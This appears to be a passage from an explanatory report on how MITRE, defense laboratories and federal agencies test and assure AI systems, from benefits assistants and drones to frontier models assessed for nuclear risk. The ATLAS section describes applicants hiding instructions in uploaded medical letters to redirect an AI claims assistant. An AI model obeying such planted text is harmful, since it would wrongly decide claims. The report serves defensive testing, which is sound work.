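The assessors therefore need 299 claims without an error. To show an error rate below 0.1 percent, they replace 0.99 with 0.999 and get 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995 claims. Dividing 3 by the tolerable error rate gives a good approximation.

The agency's answers in the earlier interview strongly affect these numbers. If it had called the severity of a wrongful denial "very high" instead of "high", the matrix would rate the risk low only if fewer than one in 1,000 claims were wrongly denied, and the test would need ten times as many claims. If it had kept "high" but counted wrongful denials per year, a low risk would mean fewer than one a year, or one in 200,000 claims. Showing that would take about 599,000 error-free claims, roughly three years'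 worth. No one will run that test, so the agency would have to accept more risk or find another safeguard.

A test that allows no errors is also hard on good systems. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 claims. The assessors can allow a few errors if they test more claims. With k errors allowed, they look for the smallest n at which a system with a 1 percent error rate would make k errors or fewer no more than 5 percent of the time:

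Σ C(n, i) × 0.01ⁱ × 0.99ⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n claims go wrong.

| Errors allowed | Claims needed | Chance that an assistant with a 0.5 percent error rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22 percent |
| 1 | 473 | 32 percent |
| 2 | 628 | 39 percent |
| 3 | 773 | 46 percent |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57 percent |

The assessors have to choose a row before they start. If they plan to check 299 claims but extend the sample to 473 after finding one error, a system with an error rate at the 1 percent limit passes about 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent.

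These figures all assume that the test claims resemble the real ones. Suppose a tenth of claimants write by hand, and the vendor supplies only typed claims for the test. Processing 299 of them without an error then puts an upper bound of 1 percent on the error rate for typed claims, but gives no information about handwritten ones. If the assistant got every handwritten claim wrong, the overall error rate could be as high as 10.9 percent (nine tenths of 1 percent, plus a tenth of 100 percent).

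A less extreme case is more worrying because it is easier to miss. If the assistant errs on 0.2 percent of typed claims and 12 percent of handwritten ones, its overall error rate is 1.38 percent, above the limit. The assistant would still pass the typed-only test 55 percent of the time, but it would pass less than 2 percent of the time if the 299 claims were drawn at random from everything the agency receives. An agency that wants both groups below 1 percent should test 299 claims from each.

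The claims must also be independent of one another. If one bad scanner tends to spoil a claimant's whole file, 300 letters from 30 claimants may give the assessors only 30 independent cases. If all 30 are clean, the assessors can conclude only that the error rate is below about 9.5 percent.

### Choosing attacks from ATLAS

Random samples reveal errors that happen by chance, but they are little help against an applicant who hides instructions in a medical letter. That applicant can keep trying until something works and then tell others. MITRE's assessors use ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), the company's public catalog of attacks on AI, for such risks.

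ATLAS sorts attacks by tactic (what the attacker wants to achieve) and technique (how the attacker tries to achieve it). It also holds case studies and mitigations, which are ways to prevent particular techniques. The September 2025 edition had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). That edition also introduced a rating for the evidence behind each technique. "Feasible" techniques have worked in research, "demonstrated" ones have worked in a realistic trial, and "realized" ones have appeared in actual incidents.

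In the benefits example, the assessors could begin by listing every place where an outsider's material reaches the assistant, most obviously uploaded letters. They would look up techniques that work through documents, set aside those that need access an applicant doesn't have, and start with attacks that criminals have already used. The red team can carry out some of these attacks with Arsenal, free software that imitates ATLAS techniques. If the vendor adds a filter for hidden text, the team tries the attacks again.

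The catalog can also show where one test will address several attacks. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that acts without constant supervision, by matching its observed behavior to ATLAS and diagramming the sequence of each attack. The researchers looked for "chokepoint" techniques that attackers depend on, since blocking one can stop several attacks.

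Ranking tests by evidence has a cost, since a technique that is only "feasible" today may be in common use within a year. ATLAS also covers only hostile acts. The assistant can misread a doctor's handwriting without any attacker, so a team that relied on the catalog alone would miss the agency's top risk. (MITRE's OCCULT tests concern something else again, namely whether language models can carry out cyberattacks themselves.)

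### Managing the risks and keeping the plan

In the fourth step, the agency uses the test results to decide whether to reduce, avoid, share or transfer each risk. Some remedies are technical, such as removing hidden text from uploads. Others change how people work. For example, the benefits agency could send handwritten claims straight to examiners, or have examiners open the original letter before they deny a claim. Engineers, administrators, trainers and managers may all be involved. The agency also has to decide which remaining risks it can accept.

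The assessors must then retest the system because fixes can introduce new faults. In MITRE's work on a hospital robot, for example, added components created new failure modes.

Everything goes into the assurance plan, which Robbins and colleagues intend to accompany the system for its whole life. It has 13 components in three groups. The management group covers activities, resources, responsible people and the agency's AI policies. Another group describes the system, its testable requirements and its risks. The six components in the last group matter most after deployment:

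- how staff record and share assurance information;
- which versions of the software and settings the assessors approved;
- what must happen before anyone changes the system, and which changes call for a new assessment;
- how users report problems, and how quickly someone must deal with them;
- who monitors the system, and how;
- which tests show that it still meets its requirements.

The program office usually owns the plan and writes it with the vendor, though responsibility may pass to others as the system moves from development into use. Monitoring can be cheap. If one examiner rechecked 25 randomly chosen claims a week against the original letters, the agency would have 300 after 12 weeks, enough to repeat the original test about four times a year. But someone has to pay for the examiner's time, and Robbins and colleagues note that the program office may need a separate contract for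 monitoring. An agency that buys only the assessment may have nobody to carry out the plan.

### How an assessment goes wrong

Checking the assistant's work after deployment usually reveals soon whether the test cases were unrepresentative. If the assistant's true error rate is below 1 percent, four or more errors in the first 100 randomly checked claims should happen less than 2 percent of the time. Errors that cluster in one office or on one type of form suggest that the test left something out. Assessors can often spot the problem earlier by asking who chose the test cases.

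A risk list written by the vendor is harder to detect because it can look very thorough. One sign is that every risk on it already has a solution, especially if the vendor sells that solution. Another is that no examiner or claimant contributed to it. Kim and colleagues designed their assurance method for third parties because outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest. That benefit is limited under MITRE's protocol, where an outsider asks the questions but the interviewee supplies the ratings. If the vendor is the interviewee, MITRE's independence does little to improve the list, so the agency should include its own examiners in the interview.

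An assurance plan can go out of date without anyone noticing. The simplest check is whether its last revision is older than the latest software release. An empty problem log is also suspicious in a system that handles thousands of claims a week, because it probably means that nobody is reporting problems. The security part goes out of date fastest. Between September and November 2025, the number of techniques in ATLAS rose from 66 to 84, according to the security company Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. In May 2026, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) reported that one of its projects had contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to expand the catalog's coverage of language models and AI agents.

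The most common failure is probably a change to the model after testing. A vendor that rents its language model from another company may not control when this happens. The agency can catch the change by comparing the version in the system's logs with the version in the plan, if the vendor discloses versions. A new model needs a new test on claims that the vendor hasn't seen, since engineers may have tuned it on the old ones. The agency should also count failed attempts, because repeated testing gives a system more chances to pass by luck. A system with a 1 percent error rate passes a fresh 299-claim test about 5 percent of the time, so a vendor that gets five attempts has about a 23 percent chance of passing at least once.

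### The lab and what it has published

MITRE opened its AI Assurance and Discovery Lab on March 25, 2024, at its headquarters in McLean, Virginia. Federal agencies could use the lab from the start, and private companies were to follow, according to MITRE (2024). An agency can bring an idea, a prototype or a system already in use. Charles Clancy, then MITRE's chief technology officer, told FedScoop that he saw the lab as a place to develop tools that different sectors could adapt.

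The lab has two instrumented rooms for observing people as they work with AI in simulated jobs. Software called the Human-Centered AI Test Harness records what they do on screen and can display questions while they work. For the benefits assistant, assessors could plant errors in some of the summaries and count how often examiners open the original letter before deciding. This would test the cautious assumption that examiners catch no errors. If they do catch some, the agency might find it can tolerate a higher error rate.

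The lab has a separate sandbox for language models, called SIREN, where staff can build test sets for a particular use. They can measure separately whether a system finds the right documents, whether it combines them properly and whether it makes things up. This helps them fix problems, because an assistant that never retrieved a medical letter needs a different fix from one that retrieved it and misread it. The lab can also use MITRE's larger computing resources, including a cluster of 248 Nvidia H100 chips.

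MITRE's five pilots covered the augmented reality microscope, the hospital robot, the biometric system, a policy search tool and a program that recommends courses of action. The most informative published result concerns the microscope. In an August 2024 presentation, MITRE (2024) describes software its staff wrote to imitate everyday faults such as poor focus, uneven lighting, colored distortion from the lens and dark edges. These faults caused problems in identifying potentially cancerous cells. MITRE gave the company a report and suggested refining the microscope further before clinical use.

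MITRE's tests showed that bad focus lowers the software's accuracy, a weakness that its high scores on scanned slides could hide. This is a good example of what assurance can add to a benchmark. But the presentation doesn't include how many slides the team tested, how much accuracy fell or whether the company fixed the problem, so an outsider can't tell how bad the focus has to be to matter.

In a review of identity checks, MITRE found that cameras didn't always capture faces and documents properly and that face matching could work less well for some demographic groups. The document checks were also vulnerable to falsified data, so MITRE suggested looking up records in an online database. Again, the findings include no error rates.

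The robot is the most thoroughly documented case. It finds a patient's room, confirms who the patient is and measures vital signs with a camera. The team identified 58 risks and worried most that the robot would mistake one patient for another or get lost. They added several identity checks, including wristbands and dates of birth, and a separate positioning system to confirm where the robot was. After tests in simulation, on the robot and with human participants, they judged the risks adequately controlled.

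MITRE had written the robot's software itself, though, so this case shows that the process helps a careful developer but doesn't show how it would work with a reluctant vendor. The team also wrote the parts of the assurance plan that cover the period after deployment but never put them into effect. The plan's value depends heavily on those parts, and no test of them appears in any of the pilot accounts.

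The lab's stated aims include increasing the use of AI as well as reducing its risks. Mark Peters, MITRE's chief executive, similarly said in MITRE (2026) that independent testing is what enables adoption at scale, and the company's two NIST-funded AI centers also aim to speed adoption. An assessor with that goal could be tempted to find systems nearly ready. The advice on the microscope is some evidence against this, because following it would have delayed a product that the Defense Department had helped develop.

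### Outside evidence

No outside study appears to have measured whether agencies that follow MITRE's process have fewer errors or incidents, or make better decisions. The evidence comes mostly from MITRE and its partners and concerns whether people can carry out the process and find it useful.

The largest civilian trial since the first pilots took place at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal medical research agency, which worked with MITRE on pilots that used real research projects (NIH 2026). Six other institutions contributed to the report, including Massachusetts General Hospital and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The pilots found that researchers lacked standard guidance, benchmarks and tools, and often built their own at considerable cost. The partners recommended a new assurance lab to supply them. The findings are useful evidence of a need, but the published summary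 does not report any measurements of whether the pilots made any AI system safer or more accurate. MITRE might also gain work from the lab it helped to recommend.

A separate effort in health care raises doubts about demand. The Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit that Brian Anderson helped found while working at MITRE and now heads, planned a national network of about 30 labs to test AI before hospitals bought it, but dropped the idea in 2025. Anderson told Fierce Healthcare (*CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*) that doctors and nurses turned out to care more about monitoring after deployment. One well-resourced hospital was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. In October 2025, five months before the NIH recommendation, two leaders of the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the NIH, wrote that the department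 would not make taxpayers fund assurance labs.

The coalition's labs never tested MITRE's process, so their collapse is weak evidence of whether it works. But Anderson's explanation suggests that agencies may benefit most from the monitoring part of the assurance plan, which has the least published evidence behind it. An agency with several similar offices could run a fair trial without much difficulty. It could give some offices a fully assessed and monitored assistant and the others the same assistant with the vendor's usual support, then compare how many decisions claimants overturn on appeal.

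## How the Applied Physics Laboratory and other defense centers test military AI

The Applied Physics Laboratory and the other defense centers have to gather evidence about combat conditions that they can't fully reproduce. They rarely have records as good as those of a benefits agency, which can test an AI assistant on old claims and later count how many decisions claimants overturn. Most weapons go years without being used in combat, and the next war may not resemble the last one.

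### What makes military systems harder to test

Suppose the Army is considering a surveillance drone whose software finds vehicles in video. An enemy who knows about the drone will hide vehicles under netting or put out decoys, and will keep doing whatever works. A test against last year's camouflage may therefore overstate how well the drone will do this year.

Testers also can't arrange every kind of weather, terrain and attack. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, says in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live tests of all combat scenarios aren't feasible. It uses simulation to fill the gaps and wants testers to keep checking the simulations against physical tests. If simulated fog is thinner than real fog, for example, every simulated flight through fog will have the same error.

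The drone is only one part of a larger system. At the command post, other software may combine its report with radar data before an officer decides whether to strike. In June 2026 the department launched Agent Network, in which AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions that such agents weaken. For example, testers normally assume that the system they tested in March is the one soldiers will use in June, but an agent that remembers past missions changes in between, even if nobody updates it. Testers also tend to assume that a system will work if each of its parts works, but two agents can each produce a valid plan that conflicts with the other's.

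Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims, such as that an agent behaves acceptably within a defined set of missions and that its behavior varies by a known amount from run to run. They also want test evidence to have an expiry date.

The military tries to keep testers separate from developers, because developers have reasons to prefer easy tests. In the Air Force, developmental testing centers on flight safety and whether a system meets its contract, while operational testing concerns tactics and how crews will use the system, according to *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a National Academies study. The military services have their own operational testers. Above them is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in 1983 to oversee their test plans and report independently on the results.

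### Building an assurance case

The April 2025 framework by Kapusta and colleagues, including a researcher at the Applied Physics Laboratory, is meant to bring all this evidence together. Its top-level claim is that a system will meet its goals without unacceptable risk throughout its life, as long as it is used within a defined scope. Developers support this claim with an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence.

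In the first phase, the developers describe the mission and the system, including how people might misuse it. They then divide the top-level claim into smaller ones. For the drone, one might be that it finds at least 90 percent of uncovered vehicles in daylight from below 2,000 meters, and another that operators can tell within a minute when the camera has failed. The developers also write the assurance plan and decide what evidence each claim needs and who will review it.

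In the second phase, assessors plan a test, run it and analyze the results. The developers fix what went wrong and check that the fix worked, and reviewers then examine the assurance case. These steps repeat until the people with a stake in the system accept the top-level claim.

The third phase lasts as long as the system is in use. As in MITRE's assurance plan, staff monitor the system, collect complaints and control versions. They also reassess it at regular intervals and whenever they find an unexpected risk. Retraining the model counts as a modification, so it must go through the same controls as any other change.

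Kapusta and colleagues make a good argument for combining security and safety evidence. In their hypothetical example, a security team looks for ordinary software flaws in a robot while a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot without asking whether a doctored image could make it move dangerously. Separate offices may also make developers repeat a test or rewrite the same report several times.

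However, the framework does little to guarantee independence. A system counts as "assured" once the relevant people have enough confidence in it and accept the case, and the developers set the criteria for expressing that confidence. The framework assigns no specific roles, so the Army would need some other rule to make the developer hand the drone to an outside tester. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programs need more detail before they can apply the process.

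The hardest part is often explaining why the evidence supports the claim. If the evidence is ninety successful flights in Arizona and the claim is about northern Europe in winter, someone has to explain why those flights support it. Richard and colleagues consider this explanation the weak point for AI agents, because a program can complete all the required tests and still have little basis for predicting what the agents will do in the field.

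### CDAO's guidance, from data to mission

CDAO, the department's AI office, distinguishes four kinds of testing in *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). The last column shows how each applies to the drone.

| Kind of testing | What testers examine | A question about the drone |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | The model and its data, measured against the needs of the system and mission | How many vehicles does it miss in fog? |
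| Systems integration | Reliability, compatibility and security of the model inside the system | Can the drone's own computer keep up with live video? |
| Human-systems integration | Whether the AI helps people understand a situation, decide and act | Do operators still look where the software has marked nothing? |
| Operational | Typical missions in a realistic setting against realistic adversaries | Does the unit find a hidden enemy in time? |

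Model testing starts with the data. The drone's testers would need images that the developers had never seen, because otherwise the model might score well by recognizing the same ten trucks on the same training range. They would also need a record of the place, weather, height and vehicles in each image. They would then report misses and false alarms separately for each important condition, since an average can hide a failure in fog.

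The last step is to record the versions of the data and model, the settings and the results in enough detail for another team to repeat the test. CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability program supplies software for testing models and making the tests reproducible and traceable. CDAO also asks program managers how they will share evaluation results and what would lead them to retire a capability.

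A calculation shows why the other three kinds of testing matter. Suppose the drone scans 10,000 patches of ground, 20 of which contain a vehicle. The model finds 95 percent of the vehicles and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of the empty patches. Operators get 19 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so 84 percent of the alerts are wrong. Operators may soon start ignoring the model, even though both of its scores look excellent.

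Software programs write their test strategies under two Department of Defense instructions, and CDAO's guidance adds more specific material on AI metrics and operating conditions, according to *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026). In December 2024, the department issued separate rules for operational testers of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

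The department has had trouble providing the staff and authority to carry out its guidance. CDAO used to report directly to the deputy secretary, but an August 2025 memo placed it under the research and engineering office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, some analysts saw this as a possible sign that AI had become less of a priority. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

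Models also change faster than people can test them by hand. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were looking for a system to test new models against mission-specific benchmarks as developers release them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026). They also wanted it to evaluate how well people and AI work together. (CDAO buys some of its testing from commercial contractors as well.)

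### Choosing 16 flights out of 1,024

Suppose the drone's testers care about five factors, each with four levels:

- light (noon, dusk, moonlight or darkness);
- weather (clear, rain, fog or snow);
- terrain (plain, forest, hills or town);
- height (500, 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 meters);
- concealment (none, netting, smoke or decoys).

There are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Flying them all would take about two years at two flights per working day. But 16 flights are enough to include every pair of levels from different factors. Each cell in the grid below is one flight.

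| | Clear | Rain | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | Plain, 500 m, none | Forest, 2,000 m, decoys | Hills, 4,000 m, netting | Town, 1,000 m, smoke |
| Dusk | Forest, 1,000 m, netting | Plain, 4,000 m, smoke | Town, 2,000 m, none | Hills, 500 m, decoys |
| Moonlight | Hills, 2,000 m, smoke | Town, 500 m, netting | Plain, 1,000 m, decoys | Forest, 4,000 m, none |
| Darkness | Town, 4,000 m, decoys | Hills, 1,000 m, none | Forest, 500 m, smoke | Plain, 2,000 m, netting |

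Covering every pair of levels takes at least 16 flights, because light and weather alone form 16 pairs. Five factors make ten pairs of factors, each with 16 pairs of levels, or 160 level pairs in all. Each flight covers ten level pairs, so 16 flights can cover all 160 only if none repeats. Statisticians call such a plan an orthogonal array.

The plan works well if failures come from one condition or from two together. If the software fails in smoke at dusk, the flight at dusk in the rain will probably reveal it. But the 16 flights include only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three conditions. For example, the drone flies in fog over forest, in fog against netting, and over forest against netting, but never in all three at once, so software that fails only in that combination will pass every test.

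The flights also give little information about how often the software fails. If it fails on one in five flights in fog over forest, the only test flight in those conditions still has an 80 percent chance of going well. Even if 16 randomly chosen flights all went well, testers using the sample-size formula for the benefits assistant could conclude only that the failure rate is below about 17 percent.

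When a flight fails, the cause may be unclear. A failure in darkness, fog, forest and smoke at 500 meters could come from any of the five conditions or from some combination of them. Testers would have to repeat the flight, changing one condition at a time, because the design produces too few results to isolate the cause statistically. Describing how a factor's four levels differ takes three numbers, so five factors take 15, and the overall average makes 16. Estimating those numbers uses all 16 results and leaves none for estimating random variation.

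More flights cover more combinations:

| Every combination of | Flights needed | Share of all 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors | 16 | 1.6 percent |
| Three factors | 64 | 6.3 percent |
| Four factors | 256 | 25 percent |
| All five factors | 1,024 | 100 percent |

Sixty-four flights may be the best choice if the Army can afford them. A cheaper option is to simulate all 1,024 combinations, fly 16 and compare the results. DOT&E supports the general approach of using statistical design to get more from scarce tests and combining data across tests. But no design covers factors that nobody listed, such as radio jamming, and an enemy may look for those.

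### The Applied Physics Laboratory and the X-62A

The Applied Physics Laboratory, the largest UARC, is sponsored by the Navy but also works for much of the rest of the military. In August 2022, DefenseScoop reported on research and testing there for programs throughout the Defense Department.

The Applied Physics Laboratory's best-documented AI testing project concerns air combat. The laboratory began this work in 2018 with its own research money, according to the head of its Intelligent Combat Platforms Group, quoted by Johns Hopkins APL. In 2020 DARPA, the Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered AI pilots in simulated dogfights. The laboratory built the simulator and some of the opponents. The winning AI then beat an Air Force F-16 pilot five times out of five.

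An AI with a 55 percent chance of winning each fight would win all five about 5 percent of the time, so the five wins show only that this AI probably had a better than even chance of beating this pilot in this simulator.

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program then moved the AI pilots to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses for testing. AI agents flew it in 12 tests between December 1 and 16, 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. In September 2023, an AI flew it against a human-piloted F-16 in a simulated dogfight, and in May 2024, the Secretary of the Air Force rode in the cockpit while AI flew.

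The Applied Physics Laboratory's main contribution was software called the ACE Distributed Operations Manager, which connects AI pilots from different teams to the X-62A aircraft. The laboratory's technical lead said the AI pilots couldn't fly the aircraft without it. Laboratory staff also modeled the weapons, so the aircraft could fight without firing anything, and programmed training rules and safety protocols. They set up communication links that let the pilots and the ground team see what was happening. For every flight test since late 2022, they coordinated changes to the AI pilots, the flight controls and the list of conditions to test. Without this work, testers couldn't tell whether an AI pilot had improved or something else on the aircraft had changed.

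The project is better evidence that the laboratory can build a way to test AI pilots than that the AI pilots are safe. Its press release doesn't give the result of the 2023 dogfight, or how often an agent broke a safety rule or a human had to take over. The laboratory was also both developer and tester. Johns Hopkins APL's *AI-Piloted Aviation* confirms that the laboratory's own algorithms flew the aircraft alongside those of other teams. Filling both roles is reasonable in a research program, where developers need quick feedback, but the Air Force would need someone else to judge the laboratory's algorithms before buying them.

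The X-62A has since flown harder tests. DefenseScoop reported 27 autonomous interceptions over eight flights, in which AI used live infrared data to steer the aircraft toward an airborne target. Data from a real sensor contains noise and gaps that a simulator may leave out. Kohler reports in *X-62 VISTA begins upgrade program* that the Air Force is also upgrading the aircraft's mission systems so that it can serve as a general test bed for autonomy.

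### What the other centers add

MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, an FFRDC, was another academic partner in the dogfighting program, according to Edwards Air Force Base. The laboratory's best-known test method comes from collision avoidance. Lincoln researchers used radar records to model how aircraft come close to one another, then generated large numbers of realistic encounters to test avoidance software. The method is good for studying rare events, as long as future traffic resembles the recorded traffic.

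Sandia develops Dakota, free software that runs a simulation many times with different inputs and measures how much the results vary. It isn't specific to AI, but the drone's testers could use it to find out which of the 1,024 combinations are worth testing in a real flight. The Software Engineering Institute has concentrated on language models in cybersecurity, and has worked with OpenAI on how to test them.

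The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) is closer to decisions about buying weapons. One of its FFRDCs, the Systems and Analyses Center, gives DOT&E analytical support and manages a central store of the department's test data. The store lets analysts combine results from several tests of the same weapon, but it makes the government's test office depend on a contractor for its data.

### The 2023 Air Force study and what followed

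The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) called for large changes in how the Air Force and Space Force test AI. The committee wanted a senior official for AI testing who would report to the Secretary of the Air Force and have the money and authority to make changes across the department. In 2022 the Air Force had given an operations commander the additional job of chief of AI test and operations. The committee welcomed this but still wanted a dedicated leader, which makes sense because a commander with two jobs has limited time for the second.

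The Defense Department did produce more of the rules and tools that testers needed. Its manual on operational testing of AI came out the year after the study. Researchers at the Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025) designed a framework for an "AI test harness", a shared set of data, models and testing tools that would work with several types of AI. They hoped it would inform DOT&E's policies and help train testers, but DOT&E lost most of its staff a few months later.

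### Cuts to the operational test office

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support within seven days. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), allowed the office to request contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy secretary.

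Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant and nonessential work that the law didn't require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save more than $300 million a year, about four fifths of the office's budget. A department spokesman said the change would give the military services "greater trust", according to DefenseScoop.

The office had 126 authorized civilian posts before the order, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), though early news reports gave other totals. It had recovered to 45 posts by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of weapons programs it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, but the number per civilian post still rose from 2.1 to about 3.8. Some programs left the list because they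 had finished testing, merged or ended, so the department didn't drop all of them for lack of staff.

The reorganization also abolished the directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). This may matter more for AI than the overall numbers. The office's senior deputies, who ranked roughly equal to a two-star general, also lost their posts, and less senior officials will find it harder to tell a general that a test wasn't good enough.

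Contracted testers lost work almost immediately. The order affected 100 to 200 contract staff, and much of the office's money had gone to IDA, MITRE, the defense contractor CACI and universities, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. IDA's president told employees that the department had terminated all of IDA's tasks for DOT&E and that the institute couldn't keep its current staff. IDA confirmed that it planned to cut staff but hadn't dismissed anyone when CBS News reported the terminations in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*. CBS couldn't determine how many people would lose their jobs.

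GAO also found that stopping work on the support contract disrupted DOT&E's access to test data for about two months. Remaining staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programs, sometimes in fields they didn't know, and that this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO did not identify a weapon where this had happened.

The department has given little evidence that such deep cuts to DOT&E were justified. Congress asked for a report on their effects within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, but the department still hadn't sent it in May, according to Military Times. There was a reasonable case for some cuts. Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary who had flown in the X-62A, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that DOT&E was valuable but burdensome, that its scope had grown, and that scaling it back might make sense. He also praised the contractors' rare skills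 and the office's reputation in Congress as an honest broker.

By the end of July 2026, DOT&E had also removed its annual reports from its public website. An official said this was because adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The reports were unclassified and some had been public for years, so adversaries could already have copies, though AI does make it easier to combine scattered facts. In August, POGO, a watchdog group, found the files still reachable at their old addresses and republished them.

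Congress has tried to restore some of DOT&E's capacity. In January 2026, lawmakers expressed strong support for the office in a nonbinding statement, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth* (2026). The annual defense law for fiscal 2026 requires the department to request enough money for the office to do its job, including money for contracts with FFRDCs. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Democratic lawmakers argued that the department wasn't meeting this requirement. Amy Henninger, the nominee to lead the office, promised to review how many government staff and contractors it needs, according to Breaking Defense.

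## How national laboratories and federal agencies test frontier models for weapons and cyber risks

Someone could ask a frontier model for help with a bomb, a pathogen or an attack on a power company's network. Several federal bodies test models for this risk. Secrecy complicates their work because the specialists often know the right answers but can't always show them to the company that built the model.

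### Why the testers need security clearances

To test whether a new model could help someone design a nuclear weapon, a developer's engineers can question it, but few of them could tell whether the answers are right. Many of the physicists who could grade the answers work at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. The Atomic Energy Act classifies information about nuclear weapon design from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, so these physicists, who hold security clearances, may not share what they know with engineers who don't.

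Grades can also reveal secrets. If a laboratory returned 200 answers marked right or wrong, the developer would learn which of 200 statements about nuclear weapons are true. A single overall score reveals much less, but the developer can't use it to work out what to fix.

Most of the relevant knowledge in biology and chemistry is unclassified, but evaluators keep many of their questions private because a list of the hardest steps with correct answers would help an attacker. Cybersecurity testers can build practice networks and use well-known techniques, but questions based on undisclosed software flaws or an intelligence agency's own methods may be classified.

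Secret questions also have a scientific advantage, since developers can't train a model on them, even by accident. NIST's new AI testing platform will likewise grade models on data exclusive to the program (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

### From access agreement to report

The developer and the agency first agree on which version of the model the testers get, for how long, and who may see the questions and results. The version matters because a public chatbot refuses many dangerous requests, which can hide the model's knowledge. Testers need a version that refuses less to measure that knowledge. They also need the version that the public will use, so that they can measure its safeguards.

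AI developers and the owners of test data both have secrets to protect, so NIST is working with OpenMined, which makes privacy software, on evaluations that meet the security needs of both groups.

Experts then write questions about the steps where they think an untrained person would get stuck. They can write classified questions, or unclassified substitutes that call for similar reasoning. Substitutes are cheaper to use, but someone has to show that a model that does badly on them would also do badly on the real problem.

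Testers can't send classified questions over the internet to a company's servers, so the developer has to install the model on an approved government system. Axios reported in November 2024 that the Energy Department's nuclear specialists had been testing Anthropic's Claude in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

A test's result depends heavily on how hard the testers try. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 20 on average, a single attempt will fail 95 percent of the time, but 60 independent attempts have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success. Testers may also give the model software tools or have an expert guide it. A low score after a brief test is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

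Graders have to judge both whether an answer is correct and how much it would help. A correct answer that anyone can find in a textbook adds little risk, so a good evaluation compares the model with a search engine or an older model.

The agency can receive the full findings, while the developer receives whatever its staff may legally see. The public usually learns the least.

### Anthropic's nuclear classifier

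The best-documented nuclear case involves Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the US nuclear arsenal. The NNSA began testing Claude for nuclear risks in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the NNSA and the national laboratories to develop a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into harmless and concerning ones. It should flag a request for help with a weapon but not a student's question about how reactors work.

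The NNSA and Anthropic had to build a classifier without seeing each other's most sensitive material. The NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written so that the company's staff could legally read it. Anthropic built the classifier from this list and tested it on hundreds of artificial conversations, without giving the government users' real ones. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic put the classifier's overall accuracy at 96 percent.

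Even if 299 of the test conversations had been harmless, the absence of false alarms would show only that the false-alarm rate was probably below 1 percent, by the same calculation as for the benefits assistant. Concerning conversations are probably rare, so at a rate near 1 percent, false alarms could still far outnumber correct ones, as with the drone's alerts.

Anthropic has since used the classifier on real traffic, where it raised some false alarms. News from the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which reviews flagged conversations as a group, classified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged attempts by Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running. This is a useful check, but the company did not publish how many attempts the red team made or how many the classifier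 missed.

Anthropic and the NNSA withheld the warning signs and the results of the underlying tests of Claude. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report released with the model, Anthropic said that the NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance. Outsiders can therefore see that the partnership produced a safeguard, but not how much Claude knew about nuclear weapons.

### Biology at Los Alamos

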